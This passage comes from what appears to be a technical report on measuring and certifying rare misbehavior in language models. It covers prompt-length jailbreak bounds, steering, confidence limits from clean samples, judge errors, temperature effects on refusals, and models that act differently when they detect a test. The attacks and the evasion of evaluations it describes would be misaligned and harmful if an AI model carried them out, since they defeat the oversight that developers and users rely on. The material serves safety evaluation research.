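The result is alarming because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the ill-behaved writer becomes rarer. A later version of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* estimates that for Meta's Llama models and two undesirable behaviors, $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, the ill-behaved writer has a prior probability of about two in a billion. If $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough. If training made this writer a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences.

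### What the theorem assumes

Model A is a counterexample to the informal statement because it has a nonzero probability of misbehavior, yet no prompt raises that probability above 0.001. The formal theorem doesn't apply to Model A because it contains no ill-behaved writer. Such a writer would often produce long runs of bad sentences, whereas Model A produces $n$ bad sentences in a row with probability $0.001^n$, which falls below any fixed $\alpha$ once $n$ is large enough.

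The theorem needs a persistent bad tendency, one that a stretch of bad text makes more likely to continue, and not just a nonzero rate of bad behavior. Wolf and colleagues point out that anyone can split a distribution into two components, for instance by the sources of the training data, but this doesn't guarantee a component that stays bad after every prompt, even one that asks it to stop. The evidence that some models mirror their own earlier behavior makes a persistent component plausible for some traits, though each trait has to be checked separately.

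The strength of the conclusion also depends on how bad the ill-behaved writer is. If we score misbehavior as −1 and everything else as +1, a writer who misbehaves 60% of the time has an average score of −0.2. The theorem then guarantees only that some prompt raises the misbehavior rate to nearly 60%.

The guarantee also assumes that the weights stay fixed, that the attacker can affect the model only through the prompt, and that the prompt can be any length. It covers the next sentence, not a long plan. The 2023 version required the two writers to be distinguishable after any prompt, but the later version requires this only on average, over text that the ill-behaved writer produces.

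Nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to produce disagreeable statements as a stand-in. They then fed longer and longer samples of its writing to the original model, which lost its good behavior after roughly three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. A standard system prompt encouraging good conduct delayed the change by about one sentence. This result supports the mechanism for a personality trait, but it is much weaker evidence for behaviors such as sabotage, which might not form a persistent component at all.

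In the same experiments, the estimated $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to elicit, because a shorter prompt can bring out a more distinctive tendency.

### What remains of a worst-case standard

When the theorem's assumptions hold, the worst-context rate over all prompts is roughly the same for a model with $\alpha$ of one in a thousand as for a model with $\alpha$ of one in a billion, so the measure does not reflect the improvement. A useful worst-case standard therefore has to specify a smaller set of contexts, such as the prompts that a skilled attacker can find in a week. Limiting prompt length would not help much, because at $\beta = 5$ the length needed to elicit misbehavior differs by under three sentences between the two models.

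Some common defenses only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A system prompt that encourages good conduct adds an amount proportional to its length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. If a developer draws $n$ responses and shows only the best one, the attacker needs $\log(n)/\beta$ more sentences, so choosing the best of 1,000 adds only 1.4 sentences at $\beta = 5$.

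Changing the model's internal state while it runs escapes the theorem, because the model is no longer frozen. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyze *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward good answers. They assume that the push cleanly separates good answers from bad ones in the model's last layer. If $p_0$ is the misbehavior rate without steering and $p_r$ the rate at strength $r$, their bound amounts to

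$$\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} \le e^{-2kr}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $k$ combines the width of the separation with a constant of the model. At $kr = 2$, a prompt with a 75% misbehavior rate drops to at most 5%. But if the attacker has found a prompt with a rate of 99.9%, the bound at the same strength still allows 95%. Stronger steering lowers it further, and the model then answers ordinary questions worse. Near zero, the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the strength while the gain in behavior grows in proportion to it, so light steering is a good bargain and heavy steering may not be. The guarantee also depends on the separation surviving the attacker's prompt, which is the situation most likely to break it.

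Other theoretical work also suggests that a worst-case standard is hard to meet. *Mission Impossible* (2024) concludes that even an attacker who can shift the model's output distribution only by a limited amount finds a working prompt with high probability, unless the model is already concentrated in a very safe region. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that screening out harmful prompts or responses with filters outside the model can be computationally intractable. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) argues that training which leaves every response possible, combined with filters of limited power, may fail to remove all harmful outputs. These results count against promises of a zero rate, but they don't establish how high the rate is for the prompts that people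 actually send.

### Certifying a tail measure from data

Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on a tail measure, with a stated confidence, from a sample of prompts. The *loss* is a score for a single response, such as its toxicity from 0 to 1, and the *risk* is a summary of the losses, such as their mean, a quantile or CVaR.

Zollo and colleagues use such limits to choose a chatbot's system prompt. Their method, prompt risk control, runs each candidate system prompt on a set of sample queries and computes an upper confidence bound on its risk. It keeps the candidates whose bound is below a limit $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk of every candidate it keeps is also below $\alpha$. The $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample of queries.

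One experiment tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries with the model Flan-T5-XXL. The goal was 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The system prompt that produced the most helpful responses failed to meet this limit on held-out queries. With that prompt, the response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity recommended a bomb to someone who wanted to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it. With the most helpful system prompt that met the limit, the model refused the same request. This is an improvement, but the limit does not restrict how toxic the remaining responses, up to 7.5% of the total, can be.

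A simple way to bound a quantile shows why the far tail is so hard to reach. A result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true quantile at every level is no higher than the sample quantile taken

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

further along. For 3,500 queries and 95% confidence, that is 2.3 percentage points. The sample's 94.8th percentile is then a safe bound on the true 92.5th. For the 99.95th percentile, the calculation runs off the end of the sample, and the only available bound is the highest possible loss. It would take about 7.4 million queries to do better this way. The Berk–Jones bound that Zollo and colleagues used is tighter near the extremes.

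Chen and colleagues' method, conformal tail risk control, sets a cutoff on scores from an inexpensive automatic scorer that may disagree with human judgment. For each sample prompt, they draw many responses and collect human ratings of them. For each of a range of cutoffs, they keep the responses that score below it and record the worst human rating among those. Raising the cutoff lets more responses through, so this worst rating can only stay the same or get worse. They compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the worst rating at each cutoff, then choose the highest cutoff for which the bound is within the limit both there and at every lower cutoff. In use, the model draws responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer.

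The method assumes nothing about how the language model works. It also works with a poor automatic scorer, but at a higher cost, because the model has to draw more responses before one passes. In tests on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, the method kept CVaR within its target on held-out prompts. However, the "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier, and the smallest tail tested was the worst 10%. The main guarantee is also asymptotic, so the stated confidence holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. Chen and colleagues give two variants with guarantees that hold for finite samples, but these are more conservative and need more draws. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the approach to control CVaR during a model's training. Its guarantee requires that losses move in only one direction as the cutoff changes and that the order of the data carries no information.

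The tail of the losses differs from the tail of the within-context misbehavior rates. If a tester draws one response per context and the judge only marks it good or bad, every quantile and every CVaR of the loss is identical for A, B and C, since all three fail equally often. Recording the worst of several responses per context does separate them. With 40 responses and no cutoff, at least one is bad in 3.9% of contexts for A, 0.1% for B and 1% for C. B therefore ranks best and A worst, the reverse of their order by worst context. To certify a quantile of the within-context rates, a tester would have to estimate the rate in each sampled context and use that estimate as the loss.

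All of these guarantees also depend on accurate scoring and on sample prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. Zollo and colleagues require independent draws from the deployment distribution and the same temperature in testing as in use. They add that the guarantee covers the population, not each person in it.

They also worked out a correction for a known change in traffic. It estimates how much more common each kind of query will be in the new traffic, resamples the old data to match, and widens the bound to allow for errors in those estimates. They tried it with 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones from people trying to provoke harmful responses. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the true figure of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound held, but at 0.0154 it was almost 19 times the true figure.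 Even this correction needs a sample of the new queries in advance, which isn't available when an attacker invents a new kind of prompt.

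## What a finite number of clean samples can prove

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful responses in a safety test. Such a result rules out high rates of misbehavior but not low ones. The lowest rate it can rule out depends on the number of samples and on several assumptions that often fail for language models.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent samples, each with probability $p$ of being misbehavior. All of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

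$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1%.

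| Upper limit on the rate | Clean samples for 95% confidence | Clean samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

These numbers are for plain sampling, and methods that steer the model toward harmful responses can need far fewer samples. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, which we could say only if we had some view beforehand of which rates were likely.

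Public benchmarks are small by this measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. A perfect score on AdvBench shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight benchmarks the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 701.

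Published zeros can also be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted challenge tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These counts can't simply be used as $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even less informative, since it might be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

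The tester should also choose $n$ in advance. A model with a rate of one in a thousand passes a test of 2,995 samples about 5% of the time. If the tester discards each failed run and starts again, that model will more likely than not pass within 14 runs.

The limit also doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of failures that testing has not yet found, and it acknowledges that its method has the same gap.

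### When some samples are bad

For a nonzero count, the standard tool is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Suppose $x$ of the $n$ samples are bad. The upper end of the interval, $p_U$, is the rate at which a tester would see $x$ or fewer bad samples only 2.5% of the time. The lower end, $p_L$, is the rate at which a tester would see $x$ or more only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

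Three bad responses in 10,000 give an observed rate of 0.03% and a 95% interval from about 0.006% to 0.088%. The upper end is 14 times the lower one, so three failures determine little more than the rate's order of magnitude. With zero failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than $3/n$ because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

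A single failure raises the number of samples needed to prove a low misbehavior rate. A one-sided limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples if none are bad, and about 4,700 if one is.

### What aviation engineers found

Flight-control software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than $10^{-9}$. Such a system would run for about $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

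They examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one test program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue that showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem. The same caution applies when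 a developer multiplies a model's misbehavior rate by the share of misbehavior that a monitoring program misses. If the monitor is especially likely to miss the cases in which this model misbehaves, the product is too low.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a response takes seconds and many copies can run at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception, calculating that a system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. A model that answers a billion queries a day produces three billion responses in three days. Long agent runs are still slow to test, because three billion runs of an hour each would take 10,000 copies 34 years.

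Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their 1993 article, in which they reached conclusions similar to Butler and Finelli's. They stand by its basic message but deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Cheap computing has since made very large simulated tests feasible. They say the main doubts then become whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy. Both doubts are serious for language models.

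### Adding prior evidence

A *Bayesian* analysis combines test results with earlier knowledge. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a medical example in which doctors inject a new contrast agent into 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and Winkler and colleagues suppose that the new one probably resembles it. With a prior centered on 0.15%, the 95% limit after the test falls to 0.11%.

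Most of that improvement comes from the prior. Statisticians often try to avoid choosing one by using a "noninformative" prior, meant to express ignorance, but Winkler and colleagues show that the usual noninformative priors give very different limits when there are no failures. In the same example, the limit ranges from nearly zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior.

The prior matters even more when the target rate is very low. Suppose we give even odds to two possibilities, that a model misbehaves once in a billion responses or once in 100,000. A run of 1,000 clean samples is almost certain in the first case and 99% likely in the second. Such a run raises the probability of the safer rate from 50% to just 50.25%, so anyone who is confident in the safer rate afterward must have been almost as confident beforehand.

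*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a more cautious approach. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior consistent with them. Suppose a developer can justify 90% confidence that the misbehavior rate is at most one in a million, but can't justify any further beliefs about the rate. After 3,000 clean samples, confidence that the rate is at most one in a thousand rises to at least 99.4%. But the guaranteed confidence in the one-in-a-million limit stays at 90% no matter how many clean samples follow, because the remaining 10% of the probability could all lie just above that limit, where the test results would look the same.

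*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends this approach to tests that may not be independent. The calculation includes the assessor's doubts about independence and still gives an upper limit after a run without failures.

This answers the objection that testing alone proves too little, provided there is good prior evidence about the system. For a new language model, that evidence would have to come from its predecessors or its training, and there is no agreed way to convert either into a misbehavior rate. Littlewood and Strigini complain that even for conventional safety software, engineers who follow the same standard disagree about what following it shows. A new model also has different abilities from its predecessor, so it may be capable of kinds of misbehavior that the predecessor's clean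 record provides no evidence about.

### Repeats do not add contexts

The rule of three assumes independent samples from the distribution that the claim is about. Suppose one context in 10,000 contains a trigger that always causes misbehavior, and the model behaves perfectly everywhere else. Its mean rate is one in 10,000. A tester picks 1,000 contexts at random and draws 1,000 samples from each, for a million samples in all. The chance that at least one of the contexts contains the trigger is

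$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

So all million samples are clean about nine times out of ten. The rule of three with $n$ = 1,000,000 then gives an upper limit of three in a million on the mean rate, but the true rate is 33 times higher. The method should set the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time, but here it does so about 90% of the time.

If a tester draws 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 contexts, the samples from one context share whatever that context contains. For a trigger that always works, the tester has therefore made only 1,000 observations, and if all are clean, they limit the share of trigger contexts to about 3 in 1,000. If the trigger appeared in 1 in 10,000 contexts, drawing the same million samples from a million fresh contexts would hit it about 100 times.

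Repeated samples from the same context can help find a trigger that works only some of the time. If the trigger worked 1% of the time, a tester would usually miss it with one sample from a trigger context but almost certainly find it with 1,000. But a tester who wants the lowest possible limit on the mean rate should draw each sample from a new context.

### Changes in traffic and in the model

A limit on the mean rate applies to the distribution of contexts the tester sampled. If the traffic changes so that no context becomes more than $c$ times as common, the mean rate can grow at most $c$-fold, and the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3c/n$. With $c = 100$, three million clean samples support a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The samples give no limit for contexts missing from the test distribution, such as those involving a tool released after the test.

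*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives certificates that put an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. The paper warns that these certificates hold only if test results carry over to actual use, and that audits don't test whether they do.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean samples also restarts at zero when the model is trained further or its sampler settings change. The old results become prior evidence, which is useful only to the extent that the new policy resembles the old one. A developer who finds one bad response in three million and trains the model to avoid it can't use the other 2,999,999 as proof that the new version is safe.

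### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of bad responses that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

of all responses. Take a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a judge that catches 90% of bad responses, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A million samples then contain ten bad responses, nine of which the judge flags, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is real.

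Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply to language models acting as judges. It works well when misbehavior is common. When the true rate is one in 100,000, a test of a million samples yields nine real flags and about 1,000 false ones that must be subtracted, and the number of false flags varies by about 32 between tests through chance alone. The tester must also know $f$ very precisely. Just to shrink the standard error of $f$ to the size of the true rate, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about ten million harmless responses.

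Those checks also have to use responses like the ones being measured. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if a judge makes more mistakes on riskier material, error rates from a convenient validation set will mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge errs equally often on all of them. It also finds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because $s - f$ is then small.

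People can correct false alarms by rereading the thousand or so flagged responses and picking out the nine real ones. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among 999,000 unflagged responses. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one case it flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to use. If a judge catches each bad response with probability $s$, zero flags in $n$ samples give a limit of $3/(sn)$. At $s$ = 0.2, 3,000 samples without a flag support a limit of only 1 in 200. If the judge never recognizes some kind of misbehavior, no number of samples will reveal it.

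Assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate can also be a mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening program for genetic disorders that had tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result when one author's daughter tested positive. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three upper limit on the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, her chance of having it was 1.8%. Using their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. Using the upper limit, which seems cautious, made a real alarm easier to dismiss, and it would do the same for a safety team deciding whether to investigate its judge's first flag.

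### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when the context suggests a test, such as through an implausible company name or a file that is too conveniently placed. Anthropic's hacking model became more careful when its reasoning stated that the situation was real. The opposite pattern would be worse for a tester. If a model misbehaves only when it finds no sign of a test, and every test context contains such a sign, we should expect even three billion samples to be clean.

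Statistically, this is a change in traffic, but it is harder to handle than most because the feature that distinguishes the test from real use also controls the model's behavior. More samples from the same test don't help, but replaying contexts from real use does, as long as the replay contains no signs that it is a test.

### A lower limit with no sampling error

When every sample is clean, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is zero. In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues described a way to raise that lower end for one fixed prompt, without the usual 5% chance of error.

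Their program explores a small part of the model's tree of possible responses and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. It calculates each branch's exact probability from the model's token probabilities. The branches don't overlap, and any harmful branches the program missed could only add to the total, so the sum can never exceed the true within-context rate. In the earlier scam example, where the true rate is 0.0023, a search that found only the path "Sure, then helps" would prove a rate of at least 0.0018.

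The judge in this method labels partial responses, and every continuation of a harmful one also counts as harmful. One short branch can therefore account for an enormous number of complete responses. To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. The search favors branches that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the limit remains valid.

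In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the harmful-response rate. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the rate was at least $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in 2.4 million, which is enough to refute a claim that it is below one in ten million. However, this bound is certain only for the rate of responses the judge labels harmful. The judge here was a list of forbidden words such as "sulfuric acid", which can appear in a harmless answer.

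A lower limit cannot show that a model is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree may contain any amount of harm. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for software packages to hack a neighbor's Wi-Fi. At one setting, 10% of ordinary samples were harmful, while the tree search proved only that the rate was at least $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$. Both figures are correct, but someone who mistook the second for an estimate would think the model almost perfectly safe.

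In principle, a search of the same tree could give a guaranteed upper limit on the misbehavior rate by adding up the probabilities of the harmless responses it finds and subtracting the total from one. To prove a rate below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless responses whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. That would be far too many responses to list, unless the model nearly always gives one of a few stock refusals.

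## Experiments on temperature, decoding and repeat runs

A misbehavior rate is a property of a policy, which includes the sampler. Temperature is the simplest sampler setting to change, and we can calculate exactly how it affects a choice between two tokens.

### What temperature does to rare and common acts

The *odds* of one token against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The sampler divides every score by $T$ before it applies softmax, so the odds at temperature $T$ are the odds at $T = 1$ raised to the power $1/T$:

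$$\text{odds}_T = (\text{odds}_1)^{1/T}$$

Suppose one token decides whether a model complies with a harmful request, and the odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000 at $T = 1$. The table shows how temperature changes these odds and those of an act that the model chooses 60% of the time at $T = 1$.

| Temperature | Odds of the rare act | Probability of the 60% act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | never happens | 100% |
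| 0.3 | 1 to 10 billion | 79% |
| 0.7 | 1 to 19,000 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 1 to 1,000 | 60% |
| 1.3 | 1 to 200 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 1 to 32 | 55% |

Lowering the temperature makes rare acts rarer and common acts more common. At zero, an act with a 40% chance never happens and one with a 60% chance always happens. A test under greedy decoding that finds no misbehavior is therefore weak evidence about how the same weights behave at $T = 1$. If a model at $T = 1$ complied 10% of the time with every request in a test, greedy decoding could still produce three million refusals in a row. The rule of three would then give a limit of one in a million, which would be correct for the greedy policy but far too low for users at $T = 1$.

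A full response involves many choices, and temperature affects all of them. The scam model from earlier complies about once in 435 responses at $T = 1$. Applying the formula at each of its two steps gives about once in 6,500 at $T = 0.7$ and once in 100 at $T = 1.3$.

Greedy decoding can also turn a minority behavior into a certainty. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and "I can't" 30% of the time, and that the opening determines whether it complies or refuses. It refuses 60% of requests at $T = 1$. Under greedy decoding it always complies, because the refusals are split between two openings and each is less likely than "Sure".

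A different side effect of high temperatures is that the model can produce gibberish. Suppose one sensible token has nearly all the probability and 100,000 nonsensical tokens have a billionth each. The chance of sampling a nonsensical token is 0.01% at $T = 1$, 1.2% at $T = 1.3$ and 76% at $T = 2$. Gibberish can't help anyone run a scam, so a low rate of harmful responses at a very high temperature is not a sign of good conduct.

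### Tests over seeds and temperatures

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to disrupt the safety training of open models. Later experiments measured how much these settings affect safety, and their results differ.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the five labels for a request differed 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1.

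These "flip rates" are not misbehavior rates, because a flip can be a change from refusal to a hedged answer and because more seeds would produce more flips. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% in five draws and 64% in twenty. The unstable requests were also often not the most dangerous ones. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed on 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyright, while at least 16 agreed on all 15 requests about self-harm.

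Larsen also measured how often a single response matches the majority label for its request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at $T = 1$, with five seeds at each temperature. Pooling all 20 responses per request gave 92.5%. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of single tests, because each response counts toward the majority it is compared with. More importantly, the majority label is the wrong measure for rare misbehavior. If a model refuses four times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", but someone who asks five times gets what they wanted. For the 454 pairs of request and model with at least one compliant response, Larsen estimated that the median number of tries needed to get one was two, though these pairs include requests that the models usually granted.

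The share of fully compliant responses did not rise with the number of flips. It was lowest at $T = 1$, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because some responses became less coherent.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau in one version of the open model OLMo 3 7B. They sampled one response to each prompt in two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts) and AILuminate (1,200 prompts), and kept top-p at 0.9.

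| Temperature | Unsafe responses, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe responses, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The rate barely changes as the temperature rises to $T = 1$, then more than doubles at $T = 1.3$. It falls at $T = 1.6$, probably because the responses turn into gibberish, since a second judge found that no SORRY-Bench response at that temperature fulfilled the request.

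Other models respond differently to temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models after extra safety training. The share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded rose steeply once the temperature passed 0.8. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on small models after further training on harmless data. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

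In that experiment, chance during training could matter as much as chance during sampling. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. Researchers therefore can't learn much about a training method by testing only one trained copy.

One explanation for the flat results is arithmetic. Raising the temperature pushes the rate for a two-way choice toward 50% from either side. If half the requests in a test have a 10% chance of compliance and half have a 90% chance, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 1.3$ changes these to about 16% and 84%. The mean stays at 50% even though the response to every request has become less predictable. The mean can therefore stay flat while compliance rises substantially on requests where the model was nearly reliable. A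 model that almost always refuses has few requests above 50% to offset this rise, so we should expect its mean compliance rate to go up.

### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Some users want high temperatures, for instance to get more varied stories. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, studied how to give them variety without weakening refusals. They ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures up to 2.0, with ten seeds at each temperature. They also excluded unlikely tokens, which keeps most of the text coherent.

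They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and counted how often it still refused them. At $T = 2$, the refusal rate averaged 91.9% across the models. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent response other than a refusal in ten tries.

These two results suggest that the lapses were concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of a lapse, 57% of prompts would produce at least one lapse in ten tries. The comparison is rough because garbled responses also lower the 91.9% figure.

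Their remedy starts each response with greedy decoding and compares the first few tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If the text still looks like a refusal, the program finishes it greedily and returns it. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples a new response at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and slowed typical responses to other prompts by only 2 to 4%.

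The method protects the refusals a model gives under greedy decoding, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It adds no protection where the model complies under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues treat the greedy refusal as the policy set by the developer's safety training. But greedy decoding is one sampler among many, and the example with two refusal openings shows that its output can differ from what the model does most of the time.

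### Why temperature zero does not repeat

Latif and colleagues happened to run the OLMo model twice under greedy decoding with the same recorded settings. Only 63% of responses on SORRY-Bench and 55% on AILuminate were identical in the two runs. The unsafe rates in the two runs were 3.9% and 3.0% on SORRY-Bench, and 5.4% and 4.8% on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench gap is as large as the whole spread between temperatures 0 and 1 in their sweep, so the small differences within that range are not meaningful.

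Such gaps can reverse a conclusion. In the same project, two greedy evaluations gave opposite results on whether a training method had made another model safer. The trained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. Latif and colleagues then based their main comparison on eight sampled responses per prompt and found almost no difference between the two models.

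The cause is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines attributed differences between repeat runs to the changing load on the server, which alters the size of the batches. It rejected a common explanation, that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual computation rarely contains a step where that order could matter. *LLM-42* (2026) also traces the problem to batching, and adds that small errors carry over from layer to layer and token to token until they change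 the output. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) agrees that additions in an unpredictable order are uncommon in modern language models, and it makes consistency across batches a condition for accepting new chip code.

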